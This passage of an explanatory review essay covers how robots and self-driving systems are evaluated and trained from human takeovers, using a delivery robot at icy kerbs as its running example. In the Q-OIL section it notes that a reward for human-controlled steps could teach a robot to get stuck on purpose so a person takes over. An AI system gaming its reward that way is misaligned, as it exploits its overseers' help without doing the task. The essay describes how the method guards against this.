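| Dry kerb | 20,000 | 200 | 19,800 | 198 | 20,000 | 1.01 |
| Icy kerb | 200 | 190 | 10 | 6 | 200 | 20 |
| Tilted on an icy kerb | 6 | 6 | 0 | Unknown | 120 | No limit |

The tilt ranks as the largest gap, although ranking by number of takeovers would have put it last and dry kerbs first. The estimate of 120 tilts assumes that the robot would tilt at 60% of icy kerbs, as it did in its ten unaided attempts. The 95% interval for that rate is about 26% to 88%, so the robot might tilt between 52 and 176 times. The company should also consider how much harm a failure in each group would do.

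Putting all kerbs in one group would hide the gap on ice, because the company would then count 20,200 visits and 19,810 unaided attempts. But very narrow groups would contain only one or two visits each. Li and colleagues sorted their troubled states by what had gone wrong and by the part of the task the arm had to resume, such as making contact or placing an object. Nine combinations appeared in their tests, which is a manageable number.

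### The outcomes that takeovers hide

A takeover doesn't prove that the robot was about to fail. In the experiments by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. The robot's own outcomes in these cases are missing from the data because a person judged that the robot needed help.

Computer scientists call this the *selective labels problem*. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where we never learn whether a defendant the judge jailed would have returned to court. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that researchers in medicine have long studied a related problem, verification bias, which arises when doctors order a definitive test only for selected patients. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem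 at a lending company. The company had repayment records only for loans its human officers had approved, so it was hard to evaluate software that would have approved others.

The robot's ten unaided attempts on ice have the same flaw. If the operator did not take over at the kerbs that looked easiest, the true failure rate could be higher than 88%.

A standard correction is *inverse-probability weighting*, which counts each unaided attempt more heavily the less likely it was to happen:

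weight of an attempt = 1 / (probability that nobody takes over in those conditions)

Suppose the log records the thickness of the ice. The operator leaves the robot in control at 10 of 100 kerbs with thin ice, and it fails at 2 of those 10. The operator leaves it in control at only 2 of 100 kerbs with thick ice, and it fails at both. The raw failure rate is 4 in 12, or 33%. But each attempt on thin ice represents 10 kerbs and each attempt on thick ice represents 50, so the weighted rate is (2 × 10 + 2 × 50) / 200 = 60%. This estimate depends heavily on the two attempts on thick ice, and would have been 35% if one of them had succeeded.

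The method works only if the operator has some chance of not taking over in every kind of state. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this is rarely a reasonable assumption, because people always handle the cases they find clearest the same way. If the operator always takes over on thick ice, there are no attempts there to weight. The calculation then covers only thin ice and gives a failure rate of 20%, and nothing in the result shows the analyst that half the kerbs are missing.

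The weights will also be wrong if the log omits something, such as the sound of slipping wheels, that influenced both the operator's choice and the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact answers only under assumptions like these two, and otherwise derives a range for certain measures.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using human judgement to fill in the missing outcomes. Where experts almost always make the same decision, the analyst assumes that they are right and records their prediction as the outcome. For the robot, this would mean counting every habitual takeover as a prevented failure. That may be sensible when operators know the software well, but their habit could have formed with an earlier version.

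Without such assumptions, we can still calculate limits. The robot failed at 6 of the 200 icy kerbs, and it might have failed at all, some or none of the 190 where the operator took over. Its failure rate is therefore between 3% and 98%. D'Amour explains that the width of this range depends on how often the human chose differently from the software, so logging the software's proposed actions can narrow it. If the software would have driven exactly as the operator did at 50 of the 190 kerbs, and the operator got down safely, the upper limit falls to 73%. The software would have to match the operator all the way down each kerb, not just in a single action.

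A randomised trial can narrow the range further while people stay in charge, as *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) shows. Suppose a company randomly assigns icy kerbs to two groups of operators who follow different rules about when to step in. These are the results for 200 kerbs per group:

| Operators' rule | Unaided failures | Unaided successes | Possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
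| Rule A | 40 | 30 | 20% to 85% |
| Rule B | 20 | 70 | 10% to 65% |

Because the company assigned the kerbs at random, both ranges apply to the same robot on the same mix of kerbs. Apart from sampling error, its failure rate must lie between 20% and 65%.

### Testing the system directly

The easiest direct test is to run the software silently while a person does the work. The software receives the sensor data and chooses actions, but the actions are not carried out. Hospitals call this *shadow mode*. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, for example, radiologists could not see the software's results, so it did not affect patients' care. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials before live ones, although *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds that hospitals have no standard way to run them.

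Silent running suits diagnosis better than robotics, because the software's answer doesn't change the X-ray, while a robot's actions change what it sees next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that tests on recorded driving score a system in the situations the human driver reached, not the ones its own driving would have led to, and often penalise valid alternatives to what the human did. *LaWanle* (2026) adds that even a newer driving test with artificial camera views never shows the system a view that its own plan produced. At the kerb, silent running could reveal a dangerous first move, but not what the robot would do once it had tilted.

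This evidence can be weak, as in a comparison of six versions of a robot policy that Gao and colleagues cite. The versions' real success rates had a correlation of only 0.31 with how closely they matched demonstrated actions, but 0.92 with their success in a simulator designed to look like the real scenes.

A *restart test* returns the system to a state where a person took over, then lets it continue alone. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did something similar with simulated robot arms, but they started from points in ordinary runs without takeovers. They saved the full simulator and policy state every 8 or 10 steps and ran 128,340 continuations from the saved points.

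In 3,000 checks, the restarted arm repeated its recorded movements exactly. A stricter check still found that some restarts did not reproduce what the policy had observed, and the researchers had to rerun them. A company using this method should therefore check the robot's observations as well as its position.

One policy failed 66 runs. By a cautious estimate, only 14 of those runs had a saved point from which the policy had at least an even chance of succeeding by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when the arm could also use a scripted manoeuvre that paused, let go of the object if necessary and pulled back. The same manoeuvre made recovery less likely for a deliberately weakened version of the policy. In a side analysis, giving the other policy a fresh time allowance changed the verdict on 29 of 55 failures.

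Restart tests require either an accurate simulator or someone to rebuild the scene by hand. For driving, the simulator also has to predict how other road users would react, as in the replays of disengagements. Software agents are easier to restart. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for such agents, can branch from a recorded point while preserving the earlier messages, tool results and environment state. But restart tests cover only states that someone has reached and can recreate. Li and colleagues also excluded failures that caused irreversible damage, so their scores don't cover some of the worst outcomes.

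The most direct evidence comes from refusing takeovers at random in places where failure would be harmless. When an operator tries to take over at a low, quiet kerb, the software could refuse one request in five and let the robot continue, with an emergency stop still available. The company would then record the outcomes that are normally missing, and because it knows the probability of each refusal, it could calculate the right weights.

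If all 190 takeovers had happened at such kerbs, the robot would have got 38 extra attempts. If it had failed 23 of them, the 95% interval for its failure rate in these cases would be about 43% to 76%. Even with no failures in 38 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 9%.

*Body and Soul* (2026) shows why it's useful to test a robot without its supervisor. The researchers ran a robot in the same scenes with and without an AI supervisor. On its own, the robot failed in 85 scenes, and supervision turned 37 of those failures into successes. But in some other scenes, the robot succeeded on its own and failed under supervision, always after the supervisor intervened. In one run, the supervisor told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn.

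Withholding takeovers damages some groceries and delays some deliveries, and the company can't do it where the stakes are highest. Success at a low kerb on a quiet street is weak evidence of success at a high kerb beside fast traffic.

It can also be hard to tell which failures are harmless. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to recognise states from which they could not recover alone. Once a robot enters such a state, every later state in the run is also irreversible, so a person can find the point of no return by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining stretch. This takes about 10 checks for a run of 1,000 steps. But a failure can cause harm even when the robot can recover from it. For example, a robot that hits someone's ankle might still be able to drive on.

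### Estimating where the robot will struggle

Direct tests are expensive, so it would help if the model could indicate where to look for gaps. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method that requests human help in states that seem novel or risky.

To measure novelty, the method trains several copies of the policy on different random samples of the human's actions. If the copies propose very different actions in some state, the human data probably provide little guidance there. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance of finishing the task, with later success counting for less. The user sets a budget, such as 1%, and the method sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that about 1% of the states the robot has already visited exceed each one.

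The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm that had to thread a ring over a cylinder. After training, the arm worked without help:

| Who or what triggered help during training | Unaided successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Novelty or risk | 73 |
| Risk only | 49 |
| Novelty only | 49 |
| The human's own judgement | 57 |
| No interventions | 24 |

Novelty can miss familiar states that demand precision, such as the moment when the ring meets the cylinder. Risk estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states, so the method relies on them only in familiar ones. The results suggest that the two measures complement each other, but the arm trained with both also received more human help, about 44 actions per successful training run, compared with 8 for the arm trained with novelty only.

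When takeovers are habitual, this measure of novelty can miss experience gaps because it measures familiarity with the human's data. After 190 descents by the operator, an icy kerb would count as familiar even though the robot had hardly ever acted there. A company looking for such gaps should also compare each state with the robot's own unaided experience. The measure has a second weakness, which is that copies trained on similar data can all agree on the same wrong action.

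Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found other problems with programs that predict failure. They set one to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but it raised them in 26.5% of new successful runs. Another program measured how long the arm had gone without moving much. It scored 0.98 at telling failed runs from successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But every failed run had continued until time ran out, so measuring the length of a run would have scored 1. When the researchers used only the early part of each run, the program's score fell to 0.64.

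These estimates can help a company choose which states to test first, but getting no alarm in a state is poor evidence that the robot can handle it.

### When fewer takeovers are a bad sign

Success rates and measures of human takeover depend on the overseer as well as the robot, so a company may not be justified in reducing supervision just because takeovers have become rare. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the share of time steps with an active intervention, and recommends tracking it alongside the success rate. *I3L* (2026) separately measures the number of takeovers, the share of time under human control and the duration of control, which helps distinguish one long rescue from many brief corrections.

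People differ in when they step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on clear signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped. One more experienced participant waited 10 to 20 seconds to see whether a stuck robot would free itself.

Overseers can also have too much to watch. Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. The robots completed 5.1 tasks on average when people had to decide for themselves when to step in, compared with 9.2 when ThriftyDAgger requested help. The researchers suspect that watching all three robots was too difficult.

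Suppose takeovers at the 200 icy kerbs fall from 190 to 100 because the operator now has more robots to watch. If the robot still fails 60% of the time, its unaided failures will rise from 6 to 60, and the company should notice. If the log still shows only about 6, the robot may have improved, the operator may have become better at picking the easy kerbs to leave to it, or nobody may be recording the failures.

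The company could have a second person review a random sample of runs without takeovers. It could also test each new version of the software starting from the same saved takeover states, because those results don't depend on how closely the operator was watching that month.

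## Can a system learn from the takeovers themselves?

A company that finds its robots struggle with icy kerbs already has some data for training them, because every takeover there also demonstrates how to get down. Engineers can train on takeovers in several ways, some of which teach the robot to copy what the operator did, while others use the fact that the operator stepped in.

### Copying the operator in the robot's own states

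Most of these methods build on DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the method of Ross and colleagues. It repeats four steps:

1. The robot does the task with its current policy.
2. An expert goes through the states the robot reached and gives the action the expert would have chosen in each.
3. The engineers add these pairs of states and actions to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. They retrain the policy on the whole collection.

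If the robot ends up with one wheel over the edge of a kerb, the operator labels that state with the right command, and after retraining the robot has a chance to correct itself. A mistake then leads to a few bad steps instead of spoiling the rest of the run. If mistakes are repairable and the robot learns the labels well, errors compound much less, and the bound on them grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square.

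Luo and colleagues call the second step unnatural in robotics and driving, where timing matters. An operator who says afterwards how hard they would have steered at each moment can't feel how the robot responds.

In HG-DAgger (the HG stands for "human-gated"), the operator watches the robot and takes control at will, and only the actions from these takeovers are added to the training data. Luo and colleagues say the same error bound applies, although the takeovers change which states the data contain.

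When an operator habitually takes over before the robot tilts, HG-DAgger's data contain no label for the tilt. DAgger's data do, because the robot tilts and the operator then labels the tilt.

Another problem is that corrections are usually a small part of the record. If they make up 1,000 of 100,000 recorded steps, ordinary imitation gives them only 1% of the training weight. Sirius, one of the methods described in *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), gives different weights to demonstrations, the robot's own actions, human corrections and the moments just before a takeover. The robot still learns by imitation, but corrections count for more. In this example, giving each correction 25 times the weight of other steps would raise their share of the training to about 20%, but it would also make the robot copy the operator's mistakes more faithfully.

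### How good are the corrections?

In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study of eight people, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. These percentages don't measure how much better it was.

The researchers also estimated how many steps the task would take after each action if a well-trained policy then finished it. On average, the estimate was 3.16 times as high after a human correction as after the best available action, and 1.91 times as high after an action from an ordinary human demonstration. In 30% of takeovers, the robot was further from finishing at the end of the takeover than at the start.

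Part of the reason may be that people had to use a 3D mouse to move the robot arm out of an awkward position. The estimates also come from one trained policy, so they might be too low for a sound approach that the policy doesn't use. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people and the finished policies often preferred different actions in the same state, although both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. For example, one might grasp an object from the left and the other from the right. A robot that has half learned one approach could get worse by copying the other.

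### Learning from the decision to step in

Noticing that a robot is in trouble is often easier than getting it out. RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, relies on this. Its only training signal is a penalty of 1 for the robot's last action before each takeover. Reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to earlier steps, so the robot can learn to avoid the earlier actions that led to the trouble. It can therefore learn even from a correction that comes too late to be worth copying, such as emergency braking.

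The researchers tested RLIF on a simulated robot hand that turns a pen, with simulated overseers of varying skill. A score of 100 means performance equal to a reference expert's.

| Overseer's own score | RLIF | RLIF with takeovers at random moments | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| About 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

With RLIF, the hand could become far more skilful than its overseer. But even the clumsiest overseers' takeovers were timed using a separate estimate of how good each action was, which could be much better than the overseer's own handling of the pen. When Luo and colleagues made this estimate less accurate, the robot learned less. They also tested RLIF with a real person overseeing a real robot arm, which had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. After six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes, the arm succeeded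 in every test.

If an operator takes over at every icy kerb, RLIF penalises the robot whether it approaches well or badly. The robot can therefore learn only to avoid icy kerbs, much as the simulated lander learned to avoid the ground.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, also make use of the times when the operator does nothing. They assume that people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and step in if the difference is worth the effort:

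chance of takeover in state s = average over a of Φ(average over a′ of [ln h(a | s) − ln h(a′ | s)] − c)

Here h is the human's policy, a is an action drawn from it, and a′ is an action the human expects from the robot. c is the burden of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose an operator at an icy kerb would choose a slow descent 90% of the time and a fast one 10% of the time, and c is 1. The formula gives an 81% chance of takeover if the operator expects the robot to go fast, and 14% if they expect it to go slowly. So when the operator doesn't take over, that is evidence that the action they expected from the robot was good enough.

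MILE trains two neural networks together. One estimates what the person expects the robot to do. The other estimates what the person would do and also serves as the robot's new policy. Half the training signal comes from predicting whether the person took over at each step, and half from predicting what they did when they took over.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a real arm that had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. It reached 80% success after four rounds of three supervised runs, while other imitation methods barely improved. MILE also did well in simulation, but the simulated people followed its own formula for predicting takeovers, which favours it. In a study with ten real people, the formula predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network.

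The method assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do, which Korkmaz and Bıyık list as a limitation. This assumption fails when an operator acts out of an old habit. If the robot has learned to descend slowly but the operator still expects it to rush, the takeovers reflect the old software more than the current version. The formula also uses only the current state, whereas Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people respond to a lack of progress over time.

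### Corrections combined with a reward for the task

Other methods reward the robot for finishing the task and use corrections to help it do so. As Teegavarapu and colleagues describe it, HIL-SERL stores human corrections with the robot's own actions and uses reinforcement learning on both to find which actions lead to success. The robot can then abandon a poor correction if it finds something better. The drawback is that learning is slow: when four people supervised training on two simulated tasks, HIL-SERL failed to learn either within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available.

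RECAP also combines demonstrations, the robot's own runs and human corrections, according to Li and colleagues. It estimates how much better or worse each action was than expected. During training, the policy receives this rating as an extra input, which lets engineers later prompt it for highly rated actions.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus for actions like the human's. This encourages the robot to explore where people have taken it without forcing it to copy them exactly. The bonus could easily backfire, because the robot could learn to get stuck so that a person takes over, just as the delivery robot can learn to rely on its operator. If finishing the task earns 1 and each step of human control earns 0.1, a ten-step rescue earns as much as finishing.

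Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of future reward. One includes only the reward for the task. The other adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of everything afterwards from the first:

target = task reward + bonus if a human is in control + γ × (task-only value of the next state)

The actions that led to the takeover therefore get no credit for the bonus that followed. In a test where two real robot arms put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 trials, while a simpler mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning never succeeded. A human was in control for 18% of training steps with Q-OIL, compared with 25% for the simpler method.

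As people step in less often, the bonus fades and the task reward dominates. This makes sense if takeovers become rarer because the robot has improved. But if an operator keeps taking over out of habit, the bonus keeps pushing the robot to do things that operator's way.

### What 2,400 rescues taught one robot

A robot that trains on corrections also trains for longer, so the extra training alone may explain a better score afterwards. Li and colleagues designed the *FailPoint-X* benchmark to separate the two effects.

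They began with one policy, trained on 2,520 demonstrations, for a simulated arm that handles books, mugs, bottles and drawers. They collected 629 of its failures across ten groups of tasks and reserved 384 for testing. For each remaining failure, a person marked a short stretch of the recording, usually half a second to two seconds, when things had gone wrong. Software picked ten random moments within that stretch and restored the scene at each one. An operator then took over and finished the task, trying again from the same moment if the rescue failed. This took 14 hours at the controls and produced 2,400 accepted recoveries from 2,823 attempts.

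The researchers trained several versions of the original policy, all with the same number of updates. Training used 2,320 of the recoveries. They measured recovery from 240 of the reserved failures, at the three easiest difficulty levels, and success from 437 nominal starts, at all five. The arm had 1,200 steps, or one minute, for each attempt. The last column uses a stricter limit of 1.1 times the length of an average demonstration.

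| Further training | Recovery from failures | Success from nominal starts | Nominal starts, stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| Original demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Human recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Equal mix of both | 45.3% | 27.5% | 2.7% |
| Recoveries and failed runs, weighted by estimated value | 53.5% | 19.7% | 2.3% |

Training on recoveries raised the recovery rate by 29 percentage points compared with the same amount of training on ordinary demonstrations (95% confidence interval 17 to 45). This is strong evidence that a robot can learn from takeovers how to handle problems it caused. In the 154 test situations where the original policy had failed all three attempts, the version trained on recoveries succeeded in 47% of attempts, and the version trained on demonstrations succeeded in 4%.

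The benefit varied a lot between tasks. Recovery rose from 12.5% to 86% when the arm had to stand two books upright on a shelf, but it did not rise on two of the ten groups of tasks, one of which involved putting a bottle in a rack and closing a drawer.

Training only on recoveries also reduced ordinary performance from 43.9% to 14.0%. In five groups of tasks, the resulting version never succeeded from a nominal start. Mixing in the original demonstrations halved the drop but also reduced the improvement in recovery. Under the stricter time limit, the mix helped very little.

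The time limits matter because the operator moved the arm slowly. The operator's 3D mouse could send at most a quarter of the largest possible movement command in each direction. The original demonstrators, using virtual-reality equipment, exceeded that level in about a fifth to a quarter of steps. The retrained arm copied the operator's slower pace. When it succeeded from a nominal start, it typically took 1.77 times as long as an average demonstration, while the original policy took about as long as one. Nearly all the retrained arm's successes came too late for the stricter limit.

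Some of the lost performance is probably slowness rather than lost skill. We don't know how much, because the researchers stopped each nominal run after a minute and didn't record its individual movements. A run that timed out could have been slow, or it could have been stuck and would never have finished. Repeating the tests with a longer limit would help to separate the two. The recoveries may also have contributed to the loss, since they all began partway through a task and the arm would have learned little from them about how to start one.

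Adding the robot's failed runs to the human recoveries made no clear difference. Recovery improved by 1.5 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.1. But this was a weak test of what a robot can learn from its own attempts, because each failed run ended in the middle of the marked stretch. The data included the start of the trouble but not anything the robot then did to escape it.

The study used one original policy, one operator, one training run per version and no real robots. The operator was one of the authors and knew the hypotheses. The researchers planned the main comparison of recovery rates in advance. They treat the results from nominal starts as exploratory, and they chose the one-minute limit for them after seeing some of the results. They also didn't test whether 14 hours of new ordinary demonstrations would have helped as much.

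The main limitation for habitual takeovers is timing. Software chose moments when the failure was beginning or had just begun. An operator who always steps in before anything goes wrong would record few such moments, so the system might learn much less about recovery from the corrections.

An earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues also mixed rescues with demonstrations. One policy kept its ordinary performance, but its recovery rate rose by only 3 points. The rescues in that experiment came from the failures of several policies, while those in FailPoint-X all came from the failures of the policy that then learned from them. That might explain the difference in results, but neither study tested this, and the two also differed in their tasks and training.

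### Repeated rounds and fewer takeovers

One way to protect ordinary performance is to train two policies, as *Recova* does. One does the task, and the other repairs the scene when something goes wrong. An AI model monitors the camera feeds and decides when to intervene. If the recovery policy has learned a suitable repair, such as standing a fallen tile upright, it tries first. A person helps only if the recovery policy fails or has no suitable skill.

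After each round, the engineers add successful runs and human demonstrations of the task to the task policy's data. They add human repairs to the recovery policy's data, along with the robot's own repairs if a check shows that they worked, so the robot doesn't depend entirely on human examples of recovery.

On one task, drawing a mahjong tile from a wall of tiles, people took over in seven of eight runs in the first round and none of seven in the fourth. With so few runs, the true takeover rate in the fourth round could still be as high as 41%. In separate trials, however, the task policy's success on this task rose from 25% to 85% after the rounds of training, and to 90% with the recovery policy's help. Across all four real-robot tasks, average success rose from 24% to 78%, and to 88% with the recovery policy. Takeovers therefore probably fell at least partly because the robot improved,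 and not just because the monitor became more lenient.

Recova shows that a system built around corrections can come to need fewer of them. It had no comparison group that received the same corrections but never tried its own repairs, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the robot's own attempts.

### What the robot's next attempt would add

A correction teaches the robot what to do from the point of takeover. The robot will copy the correction imperfectly and may reach a state that no correction has covered. This may be why the arm that Chen and colleagues trained with human help froze near the socket.

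Further rounds of correction can cover those new states, but only if the operator lets the robot reach them. Suppose the delivery robot has learned from the operator's descents and now tilts at only 10% of the icy kerbs it attempts. If the operator still takes over at 95% of icy kerbs, the robot makes 10 attempts in 10,000 trips and tilts about once. If the operator waits to see whether a wheel slips, the robot makes 200 attempts and tilts about 20 times, and each tilt gives the operator a chance to show it how to recover. As the robot improves, the operator has to hold back more for training to continue.

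Even those 20 corrections would show only how the operator gets out of a tilt, not whether the robot's own first move would have freed the wheel or tipped the robot over. The operator could let the robot try at a low kerb on a quiet street, but it would have to practise for kerbs beside fast traffic somewhere else.

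## How can a system practise in states that people keep it out of?

A delivery robot can use a simulator to practise for a kerb beside fast traffic, since falling into the simulated road does no harm. Engineers load the scene of a recorded takeover, as they would for a restart test, but let the robot try repeatedly and adjust its policy after each result. The 190 icy kerbs where the operator took over could then provide thousands of attempts.

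### Restarting from recorded takeovers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, tried this with driving. They analysed 2,843 disengagements of self-driving cars in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt 200 cases in a simulator. Half involved a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road, and the other half an overtaking vehicle suddenly cutting in. They trained a policy on fewer than 5% of the cases and tested it on all 200.

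When the researchers built the practice scene around the moment of takeover, the policy barely improved, because the mistake had usually come earlier. Looking for the first surprising movement worked better. A model trained on the policy's own driving history predicted where each road user would go, and the researchers marked the moment when a road user made a move that the model had given a probability below 0.01%.

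In some practice runs, the pedestrian rushed out as recorded. In others, the recording stopped just before that and a program controlled the pedestrian, who then usually behaved normally. This mixture made the policy less likely to brake for every pedestrian.

| Training | Pedestrian or cyclist: collided | Passed | Cut-in: collided | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recordings | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
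| Practice built around a random moment | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| Practice built around the first surprising move | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

A run passed if the car neither collided nor got stuck. Even the best policy got stuck in 18% of the pedestrian and cyclist cases and 13% of the cut-ins.

All the tests were in simulation. The policy tested was not the software that had driven the real cars, so the study doesn't show that practice repaired the weakness behind the original takeovers. The method could also miss habitual takeovers, because it leaves a takeover out of training if no road user did anything surprising. An operator who always drives the robot down icy kerbs isn't reacting to another road user, so the method would probably discard most of those 190 takeovers.

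The benefits of restarts have been less clear in household robotics. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams competed to make a simulated robot do 100 household tasks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes restoring saved states from the policy's failed runs and recording rescues from there. Scripted rescues raised success at turning on a radio from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. On a coffee-making task, human rescues raised the average share of goals achieved from 0.267 to 0.367, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

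The team never tried the rescues on its final policy. That policy often recovered from mistakes by itself, although the 20,000 demonstrations it was trained on contained almost no recoveries. Broad training may therefore close some experience gaps without special practice, but the team concluded this from watching runs and didn't measure it.

Restarting computer-using agents from an earlier state can be unreliable. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), researchers did this by replaying the agents' saved actions, but differences in interface timing sometimes made the replay diverge from the original run. They tried up to three times and left out tasks where the replay still failed.

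### Making rare dangers common

Restarts cover only situations that a system has already reached. Waiting for new ones is slow, even in simulation, because American drivers crash about once every 500,000 miles.

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, made simulated traffic far more dangerous while keeping track of how dangerous normal traffic is. Their method trains the vehicles *around* the car being tested:

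1. Simulate traffic and estimate at each step whether the car could soon crash.
2. Delete the steps with no such risk and join up the rest.
3. Use the remaining steps to train a neural network that decides when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, and with what probability.

The deletion matters because the network would learn little from a few informative steps mixed in with millions of uneventful ones. In one experiment, the network controlled eight nearby vehicles and earned a reward for each crash. It learned to cause crashes when trained without the safe steps, which made up 99.3% of the data, but not when trained on every step.

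To work out the crash rate in normal traffic, the researchers weight each test:

weight = (probability of these events in normal traffic) / (their probability in the generated traffic)

Suppose a vehicle cuts in on one normal trip in 10,000, but on half of the generated trips. If the car crashes on 50 of 1,000 generated trips, always after a cut-in, each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated rate in normal traffic is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one crash in 100,000 trips.

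On a simulated two-lane highway, the crash rate rose from about one in 6 million tests to one in 300. The researchers needed about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million to estimate the normal crash rate equally well. They also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, where 156 tests were enough on one track and 117 on the other.

This method measures safety but doesn't train the car being tested, which Feng and colleagues leave to future work. The obvious next step is to save the dangerous situations and train the car on them, and *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) describes a loop that does this. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) comes closer to restarts, because its version of dense learning begins in states that are already critical.

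Feng and colleagues varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road in their simulator, but not the weather or temporary changes to the road. A car could use such a simulator to practise for vehicles cutting in front of it, but not for coned-off lanes or ice.

Generated dangers are also hard to make realistic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) warns that generated dangers may not occur at real-world rates, because driving data contain so few dangerous events. Its method generates dangers from human errors, such as failing to notice something or deciding badly, and assumes that crashes rise in proportion to each kind of error. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) adds that simulated road users may behave and move unrealistically. A car that practised among too many reckless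 drivers might become timid. The policy that Zhou and colleagues trained around random moments was too cautious and got stuck in 39% of the pedestrian and cyclist cases.

### Simulators learned from data

Programmers have to build the scenes and rules of an ordinary driving simulator. A learned simulator generates what the car's sensors would detect next, depending on what the car does. Waymo (2026) built one on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned to generate interactive scenes from many varied videos. Waymo adapted the model to produce camera images and lidar data, which records distances measured with lasers.

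Engineers can load a recorded drive and send the car along a different route, or type a description to change the weather. Waymo's examples include a flooded street, a truck facing the wrong way and an elephant. In principle, this could improve replays of takeovers, such as the one involving the wobbling cyclist, when the software drives where the real cameras never went.

A simulator trained only on data from a company's own vehicles could have the same gaps in experience. If test drivers always brake early, the recordings never show what happens when the car keeps going, so the simulator has to extrapolate. Waymo relies on Genie's general knowledge to simulate situations that its fleet has never observed. Videos from other sources may well show how cyclists fall, but they are less likely to show how a Waymo car handles on ice.

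Waymo says its software masters complex situations in simulation long before encountering them on public roads, but its announcement doesn't measure how much this practice helps. Two months later, Waymo cars began driving into closed freeway lanes. We don't know whether the software had practised with closed lanes, so this isn't necessarily evidence against the simulator. Waymo also says that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations, which could be a problem for practising long recoveries.

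### Practising with a real robot

If a company has no accurate simulation of ice, it can stage the failure instead. Staff could place the robot on a low kerb with one wheel over the edge and let it try to get free while someone stands ready to catch it. But this is slow, because they would have to set up and check each failure, then put everything back.

*EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) saved time by recording people making corrections with their own hands. A person wearing a head-mounted camera set up a failure, such as a brush that had missed its tube, recorded only the correction, and then set up the next failure. This produced about 517 usable recoveries per operator hour across four tabletop tasks, about 10.5 times the 49 produced when people controlled the robot remotely. Both figures account for set-up time and discarded attempts.

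A gripper can't copy a hand directly, so the method uses the videos to teach only the size and timing of a correction. The robot learns which way to move and how to handle objects from a smaller set of recoveries recorded on the robot itself. Another part of the network estimates whether anything has gone wrong, which limits the effect of recovery training on ordinary work.

| Training data for each task | Success from normal starts | Success from staged failures |
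|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary robot demonstrations | 37.5% | 0% |
| The same, plus 300 human recovery videos | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| The same, plus 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| All three, simply mixed | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| All three, with EgoRecovery's method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Each percentage comes from 80 trials. The videos were a good use of the operators' time. Using 80 robot recoveries and no videos, which would take about as long to collect as 50 recoveries and 300 videos, gave only 60% success from staged failures. Using 20 recoveries and 600 videos gave 75%, which was also worse than the mix of 50 and 300. Ordinary performance improved too, unlike in FailPoint-X.

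However, the test failures were of the same kinds as those in training. People also performed every recovery in training, so the robot had examples of what to do in these states but no attempts of its own to learn from. It could get those by practising on the same staged failures with a reward for success.

Another approach is to disturb the robot's movements while a person demonstrates the task. The software could add small steering errors as the operator drives down a kerb, so the recording shows how the operator corrects them. Ge and colleagues mention DART, a method that trains policies to handle disturbed states close to the demonstrations. But disturbances small enough to be safe are unlikely to tilt the robot, and random errors may not resemble the ones the robot makes.

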